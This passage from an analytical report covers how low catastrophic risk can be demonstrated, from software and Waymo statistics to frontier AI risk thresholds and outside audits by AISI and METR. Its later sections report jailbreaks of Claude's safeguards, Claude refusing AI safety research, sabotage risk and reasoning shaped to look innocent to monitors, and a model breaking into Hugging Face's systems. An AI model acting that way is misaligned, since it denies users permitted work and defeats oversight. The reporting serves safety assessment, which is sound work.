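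Testing can work for a system that receives few inputs. If a program makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement would take about 16 months. But flight control software typically handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers also need to know the correct output for each one.

Littlewood and Strigini report that the aviation standard for software set no numerical limit on errors because its drafters didn't trust any method of measuring them. It required good engineering practice and documentation instead. British nuclear guidelines allowed numerical claims, but nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A developer could support that claim with 30,000 test demands without a failure, and would need separate safety systems to reduce the risk further. The British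 approach is easier to audit because it limits developers to claims that evidence can support.

### What prior knowledge can add

Auditors usually know something about a system before they see test results, perhaps that its developer has a good record or that its design is simple. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the results. The auditor starts with a *prior*, a probability based on earlier knowledge, and updates it as results come in.

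Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge. After a system has run for any period without failing, this observer should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

In one of their examples, an observer had to start out about 46% confident that a system would survive a million hours in order to be 50% confident after a clean test of 1,000 hours. The test raised confidence by only four percentage points.

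An auditor therefore needs to examine where the prior came from. Suppose a company's development method has met its reliability target in all ten previous projects. If the auditor knows nothing else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will miss its target, which is far too high for a safety-critical system. Even this estimate depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

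Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but while it can establish that a program matches its specification, it cannot establish that the specification describes the real world correctly. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but nowhere near one failure in a billion hours. They admit that their model of an observer without prior knowledge is artificial. A more realistic model would change the figures but would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

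### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful case because they can be compared with human drivers and have now driven far enough for the comparison. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher (the rule of three gives the same figure). A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

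| What the cars must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone before selling rides to the public. They recommended adding simulations, pilot programmes, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

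Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. For the first 220.6 million miles, to March 2026, the Waymo safety hub reports about three serious or fatal crashes, compared with about 50 that human drivers would have had. A count as low as three could be partly due to chance, but even a true average as high as nine would be more than 80% below the human figure.

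The evidence on injuries is therefore strong. Waymo needed far fewer miles than the RAND table suggests for a 20% improvement, because the difference was much larger than 20%. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate in the RAND report, 270 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

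Waymo does the analysis itself, but it relies on crash reports that federal rules require, and it has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. It adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, though not fully for the time of day. It also adjusts for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, so the comparison may understate its advantage. The results may not apply to other roads, because the benchmark excludes freeways and, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

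The fleet has also changed. In July 2026, Waymo was beginning to test its sixth-generation driving system in a new model of car. Strictly, the count of miles used in the rule of three restarts at zero with every change to the system. In practice, the earlier miles still count as evidence if the new version resembles the old one, but somebody has to judge how similar they are.

Waymo says it puts its system through a formal safety review before deployment, and it has published the acceptance criteria. An outside auditor could check whether the company applied its own criteria and whether the test results were genuine. But no auditor could have confirmed the low rate of serious crashes before the first cars carried passengers, because the evidence for it came from passenger trips.

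### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When testing cannot establish a small probability, engineers calculate it from theories, models and data about components. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the result is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", the total probability is:

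P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The figure in the safety report is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of the catastrophe if it is. The first part of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is sound, is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about 1 in a million. The second part, which covers the case where it is flawed, is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, or about a hundred times the reported risk. The table shows how the total changes when one of the inputs changes.

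| Risk in the report | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Making the reported risk a thousand times smaller barely changes the total risk, but making the argument more reliable reduces it substantially. Auditors can therefore help even where they cannot test for the catastrophe itself. By repeating calculations and challenging assumptions, they can find flaws or reduce the chance that any remain. The possibility of a flaw matters much less if the reported risk is as high as 1 in 100.

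A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

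Ord and colleagues' main example is the risk that particle colliders will destroy the Earth. One analysis of a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

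A flawed argument can still reach a sound conclusion, as the safety case for the Brookhaven collider did. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people can only make such observations on a planet that has survived. They corrected the argument and put the risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year.

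Some physicists have given much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a discussion of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. That figure is not a sensible estimate of the total risk, because nobody could be that confident in a long physical argument.

One objection is that a flaw in a risk assessment could as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported risk is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems as likely to cause a disaster.

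The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. If it were one in a billion instead of 1%, the extra risk would almost disappear. The formula is therefore better for exposing overconfidence than for producing a precise estimate.

Engineers can reduce the problem by offering several independent arguments. In its black hole analysis, CERN argued that black holes would evaporate, that they would be harmless for another reason if they did not, and that dense stars would already have disappeared if neither was true. Several arguments help only if they do not share the same mistake, just as backup generators protect a plant only if one flood cannot disable them all.

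### Why airliners differ from reactors

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer tries to explain how airlines come so close to a failure rate of one in a billion hours if neither tests nor calculations can establish it. He argues that engineers know airliners are reliable mainly from decades of flights by similar ones. Investigators study the failures, manufacturers correct them, and each new model keeps most of the design of earlier ones. Regulators can therefore apply much of the earlier models' record to a new aircraft before it has carried a passenger.

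Downer uses a 1988 Aloha Airlines accident to illustrate what engineers can learn from aircraft in service. Part of the roof of a Boeing 737 tore off, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected any tear in the fuselage to stay small, but many tiny cracks had joined together. That expectation had been reasonable given the tests and theories of the time, and it took an accident to correct it.

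Reactors lack these advantages, in Downer's view. There are only a few hundred, their designs vary, and each runs for decades without providing much evidence about rare disasters. Airlines could gather 3 billion flight hours in about 39 years, whereas the world's reactors would need more than 7,000 years without a meltdown to demonstrate a rate of one per million reactor-years. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, killing 56 people, manufacturers used the findings to build safer jets. Meltdowns do so much harm that few people would accept them as a normal way to learn. Downer's explanation also depends on designs changing slowly, but AI companies replace their leading models within months.

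One difficulty with Downer's account is deciding which changes are small. Littlewood and Strigini note that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that was not built for it. The 737 MAX, for example, was an update of a familiar aircraft. Downer could reply that its new flight-control software departed from cautious design change, but that is easier to see after a crash than before, when a regulator has to decide how much of the earlier model's record still applies.

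Even a long record of reliability can be misleading. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 1990, when a fault in recently updated software disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

Defenders of nuclear power can also object that Downer underestimates what reactor operators know. Many reactors share the same basic design, and operators exchange reports of minor faults, so they can learn without waiting for a meltdown. Roughly 20,000 reactor-years of experience is also enough to judge a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, though not to confirm a manufacturer's claim of one in more than a million. Downer is right about risks that small, but too pessimistic if he means that experience cannot establish anything useful about reactor safety.

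## What level of risk would be acceptable for frontier AI?

Regulators of aircraft and reactors have published the level of risk they accept, even though nobody can fully demonstrate that a new design meets it. No regulator has published such a number for frontier AI. Developers decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough to train or release, and they accept some risk with each decision, whether or not anyone states it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody will obtain a biological weapon with the model's help. When the paper was written, developers did not appear to have set clear limits on risk. Some had instead listed abilities that a model should not have without extra safeguards.

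### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A *risk limit* sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. HSE's limit for the death of a member of the public, for example, is 1 in 10,000 a year. A *capability threshold* is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold at systems that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This threshold does not specify the probability of an attack.

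Developers prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before releasing it. But the risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about hostile groups, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

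Some laws use an even simpler measure, the amount of computation that went into training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to measure but is a poor predictor of harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The pledge let them define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, or in other ways, and developers have mostly chosen capabilities.

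That choice might leave a company with a threshold for cyberattacks that allows much more risk than its threshold for biological weapons, and the company would not find out unless it estimated both risks. A threshold that ignores likelihood can also be too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it.

Capabilities can also be hard to test. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model would reach it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

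### Deriving thresholds from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk limits and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set a risk limit, then build a *risk model*, which maps the paths from an AI model's capabilities to the harm. It would use the risk model to estimate the capability level at which risk exceeds the limit, and set the capability threshold there. Decisions about individual models would still rest mainly on capability tests, but the risk estimates would justify the thresholds.

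In an example with invented numbers, a government decides that a new model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Analysts think five groups will attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI.

- Without the model, the chance of a successful attack is about 5 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 2,000 a year.
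- A model that raises each group's chances by 10% adds 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit.
- A model that doubles their chances adds 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.
- The capability threshold therefore belongs where the model raises their chances by 20%.
- The developer of the model that doubles their chances could still release it with safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk.

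If there are 50 such groups instead of five, the threshold drops from 20% to 2%. The developer cannot count the groups, and even an intelligence agency may be wrong by a factor of ten.

The example also limits the absolute increase in risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Anyone setting a limit also has to say which harms it covers and over what period. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about as strict as the three combined. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's planning, but it would not cover an attack by a group that took several years to develop its weapon.

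The main advantage of a risk limit is that the company commits to it before seeing the estimate. Without one, managers who want to release a model can decide that whatever risk the analysts report is acceptable. But a limit also gives these managers a reason to push the estimate down, and they can easily do so when the inputs are this uncertain. One way to reduce this problem, which Koessler and colleagues suggest, is to have different assessors estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor controls the total. They also think that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them while estimates remain unreliable. For example, a company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

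*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would rely on the estimates more directly. Regulators would require developers to build detailed scenarios of how their systems could cause harm and to estimate the probability of each. Independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the results with predetermined limits before certifying a system for release. The paper offers this as one possible arrangement and leaves the limits to policymakers.

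Touzet and colleagues argue for using scenarios because a test score is only one input to a risk estimate. A model's score on a virology exam does not show how many people might die, because the exam leaves out the attacker, the target and the steps in between. They also want the estimates to allow for steps that tend to succeed or fail together. General Electric ignored that possibility when it multiplied three failure rates to get a one-in-a-million risk for a reactor.

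All five industries examined combine probabilities with fixed requirements, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AI developers can offer little of that kind, because they train their systems on data instead of assembling them from parts whose behaviour they understand. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on probabilities than the FAA does, although the probabilities for AI are much less reliable.

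### What developers now treat as acceptable

The European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory defines tiers based on capabilities it can measure, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. A developer could therefore set lax tiers and still comply in full. ISO 14971 has a similar weakness, because it lets makers of medical devices set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

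Anthropic's position has changed most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its policy originally specified safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now recommends safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

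For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" about the remaining danger. For the weapons threshold, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The policy does not quantify "significantly". Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the risk left after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision.

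Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. If this argument plays a major role, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report. The policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too.

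A company's argument that it adds little risk can be correct but misleading. Suppose five developers offer equally useful models to an attacker who needs only one. Withdrawing any single model changes almost nothing, so all five can truthfully report that they add almost no risk, however large the total is. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might each behave recklessly because they expected their competitors to. Anthropic's policy does require it to admit when the absolute risk is high, which at least lets outsiders respond.

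OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release rather than treating the model as unacceptable.

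OpenAI judges for itself how much risk reduction is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary on the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for standards that all developers would share. It proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and a series of thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may help compare developers' progress, but it is less directly related to harm than a test of hacking ability is. OpenAI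 acknowledges that applying the standards would still take judgement, and it proposes no maximum probability of catastrophe.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a threshold, to confirm that the risks are acceptably low. It does not define acceptable risk as a probability either.

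Behrens and Özcan contrast AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI developers define the acceptable risk themselves and also judge whether they meet it.

### Numbers proposed for an AI catastrophe

The best-known precedent for a limit on the risk of destroying humanity is from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million, because he preferred the risk of a Nazi bomb to a larger risk of ending all life. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares that limit with a 2023 survey of AI experts.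 Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5% is more than 10,000 times Compton's limit.

The comparison is rough, as the essay admits. The survey covered the whole field over an indefinite future, while Compton was deciding about one project. The essay also leaves out the benefits of AI. Compton's physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, whereas the survey collected opinions.

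The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI, which he calls the "Compton constant". He hopes that published estimates from several companies would push governments to agree on rules. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if society makes nuclear reactor operators show that a meltdown is very unlikely, it should make companies whose product might end human life show a far smaller probability of that happening.

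Another way to get a number is to extend an existing limit. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year, and it sets the limit for accidents of other sizes so that deaths multiplied by frequency stays the same. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year average 0.01 deaths a year, so the limit for an accident that kills a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year. This calculation is only an illustration, and HSE has never applied its limit to AI. The last column of the table applies a stricter rule, in which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

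| Deaths | Annual limit if ten times the deaths must be 10 times rarer | Annual limit if ten times the deaths must be 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 130 billion billion |

There are good reasons to distrust these figures. HSE based its starting point on the risk ministers judged tolerable at Canvey Island. Nobody has made a similar judgement about a million deaths. An accident on that scale could destroy the hospitals, governments and supply chains that limit the harm from smaller ones. The choice of slope alone changes the million-death limit by a factor of 20,000.

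The starting point for the extrapolation matters even more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. If the acceptable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, the range for an accident that kills a million people is 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 trillion a year.

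HSE's threshold also applies to a single site. If ten AI developers each ran a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, their combined risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year.

The extension is still useful for comparison. With 8 billion people alive, even a limit as low as Compton's 3 in a million would allow 24,000 deaths on average. As a yearly risk, it would be more than two million times higher than the extended line allows for the death of everyone, though Compton was accepting a single wartime risk, not a yearly one.

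### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

Aviation officials derived their one-in-a-billion limit from an accident rate, but AI has very little history to start from, and the systems keep changing. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts raised this difficulty at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, and that others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The reply is only partly convincing. When American officials drafted their nuclear safety goals in 1980, they already had a method for calculating the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no equivalent.

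Smaller incidents could fill some of the gap. In 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to inform later estimates.

Misuse differs from a mechanical failure, such as a pump's valve sticking by chance, because an attacker looks for whatever makes a safeguard fail. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1 in 10,000 random attempts to get dangerous instructions. Someone who makes 50,000 such attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others how. Testing ordinary use would reveal little about this risk. Any limit on misuse has to assume a certain kind of attacker, and that assumption can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic makes a similar point when it declines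 to guarantee that its safeguards will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

An airliner crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, so designers know roughly how bad the worst case is. Nobody can set such a limit for AI. The MIRI essay treats human extinction as the worst credible outcome, while other researchers consider it far-fetched. The disagreement matters because even a 1 in a million chance of 8 billion deaths adds 8,000 to the expected death toll, so the total depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

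People sometimes accept high risks for themselves. NASA allows a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, and the astronauts know the danger. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Most people an AI disaster would harm are in the public's position or a weaker one, because developers sell their services worldwide and no parliament represents everyone at risk. At Canvey Island, ministers could at least accept the danger on behalf of people who had elected their Parliament. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits for AI, but a national regulator would still be deciding for people in other countries.

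AI's potential benefits are a reason to accept more risk, as with a cancer drug. Maritime regulators have tried to measure this by using revenue to represent the benefits of aviation, calculating the benefit per death, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the method would suit AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue can also overstate the relevant benefit, which is what society would lose by waiting for a safer system. That loss may be much smaller than the total benefit AI could eventually provide. Under the current policies, the company that earns the revenue also weighs the benefits.

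### Too loose, or falsely precise?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AI developers and safety organisations are weakening standards that older industries established. They say developers have replaced the methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones of their own, and have used talk of an AI arms race to justify risks that nobody would accept in a nuclear or defence system. They want democratic institutions to decide how much risk to life is tolerable, and they regard the focus on extinction as speculative.

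The MIRI essay treats extinction as very likely and criticizes developers' standards as far too loose. It says that managers of a well-run refinery routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year from a single source, and that they do not start an operation unless they can establish its safety with the required confidence. Its author knew of no major AI developer that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. Anthropic's Risk Reports now discuss that risk, but the company's policy does not require a probability estimate.

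The lack of evidence supports the case against setting numerical limits early. By the rule of three, showing that a risk is below 1 in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. Calculation cannot make up for this lack of experience, because even a 1% chance that the safety argument is flawed can outweigh a reported risk that small. A regulator who set the limit at 1 in 100 million would have to either forbid every system or accept calculations that nobody should believe. According to the OECD, participants in the summit discussion also said that using numbers can make value judgements look like measurements.

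This objection is a strong reason not to approve a system because its estimated risk is tiny, but it matters much less when a high estimate is used to refuse one. If a developer's own experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, the risk exceeds every limit discussed here whether the true figure is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. A rough limit could therefore stop the most dangerous projects long before estimates are good enough to certify the safest. It would work only if developers reported their estimates honestly, and a limit gives them a reason to understate the risk.

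Waiting for better data is also risky, since the data might come from a disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries got their limits only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety rules for its federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Regulators could start with harms that are easier to count. Cybercrime already causes losses that insurers and police can record, so regulators would have some evidence for setting a limit on the damage an AI system adds, but almost none for setting a limit on loss of control.

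The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. In a refinery or an aircraft factory, the operator must show that the risk is low enough, and a lack of evidence counts against starting. Anthropic fully accepts that burden only when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when they have accepted it too. If developers always bore the burden, the exact limit would matter less, because at present none of them could show that the annual risk of catastrophe from a system capable of causing one was even as low as 1 in 10,000.

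## What have outside assessments of frontier AI established so far?

Outsiders who assess AI developers have mostly asked narrower questions than whether the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. For example, they have tested whether a new model can help with hacking, or checked whether a company's argument for its model's safety is sound. They have found mistakes in the companies' work. They have also tended to agree that the models they examined posed little risk of catastrophe, though not always for the reasons the companies gave.

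### The field at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most assessors had only *black-box access*, meaning they could send a model prompts and read its answers, as any customer can. A few government institutes had also seen internal documents and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Hardly anyone outside the companies could examine a model's internal workings.

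Assessors mainly tested what models could do and, increasingly, whether they tended to deceive people. They gave much less attention to how companies managed risk or whether the safeguards around a model worked. Each assessment covered one version of a system, and companies often updated the system without letting assessors test it again. The tests also varied in quality, and some used questions that a model might have seen during training, which can make it look more capable than it is.

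Companies took part voluntarily and agreed the terms with assessors in confidential contracts. The companies' published accounts of the results sometimes did not name the assessor. Assessors depended on developers for access and sometimes for money, which gave them some of the same reasons to be lenient that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives a similar account in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. It distinguishes between repeating a developer's tests and reviewing their design, and each can miss problems that the other finds. Repeating a biology test may reveal a scoring error, but if the test measures general knowledge of biology instead of the ability to make a weapon, the repeat will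 be just as misleading as the original. A reviewer of the design can notice that problem but will not see errors that appear only when the test runs.

### Tests and reviews before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested several leading models before their release. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the limited time available, they tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its built-in safeguards worked. Both found that they could routinely get past the safeguards. That result applies to the model's own refusals, not to other measures a company can use to catch misuse, such as monitoring accounts. AISI has said that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

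AISI's testing has also exposed less alarming problems. Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic says this was especially common in AISI's tests. Anthropic reported a marked improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it asked for the cause of the improvement and dropped its objection after Anthropic explained it privately.

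Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so OpenAI could not withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even these did not reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. It asked a small group of outside experts to review the method. According to OpenAI's model card, the experts read a draft and some confidential details, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

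The experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the experts had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a laboratory troubleshooting test with questions the model could not have seen before. The experts reviewed the method, so their advice could improve the experiment but not confirm that OpenAI had reported the results correctly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

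METR has repeatedly examined Anthropic's safety arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its later review of Opus 4.6 both concern *sabotage*, here meaning that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For instance, it could corrupt the training data of future models. METR (2026) and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concern the danger that AI will take over and speed up research and development.

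| Published | Question | Access and time | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Is the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Unredacted drafts, internal documents and answers from staff, over about ten weeks | The risk is low |
| March 2026 | Is the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 very low? | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions, over about three weeks | Very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims are weak |
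| May 2026 | Is there a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research? | Anthropic's report and some confidential material | Yes, but the report's evidence does not establish it |
| November 2026 | Was the same risk low for Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026, and had they crossed its early warning threshold? | Extensive internal data and staff interviews, over 11 weeks | The risk was low, but they had plausibly crossed the threshold |

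Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four grades of assurance. Anthropic made the argument and supplied most of the evidence, and METR checked it, much as an auditor does in an attestation engagement.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake in its report. Anthropic monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out, which is a poorer guide to a model's intentions if training has rewarded the model for making that reasoning look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Assessors who could only send the model prompts would have had little chance of discovering this.

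METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up its models. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but it managed only one such interview before publishing its review. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems with Anthropic's report, but the published version lists three, partly because Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime.

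METR's agreement in 2025 also depended on the models' limited capabilities. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue harmful aims without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests. It considered this unlikely, and thought the model was in any case too limited to pose a significant risk of sabotage. Such an argument has to be made again for each more capable model.

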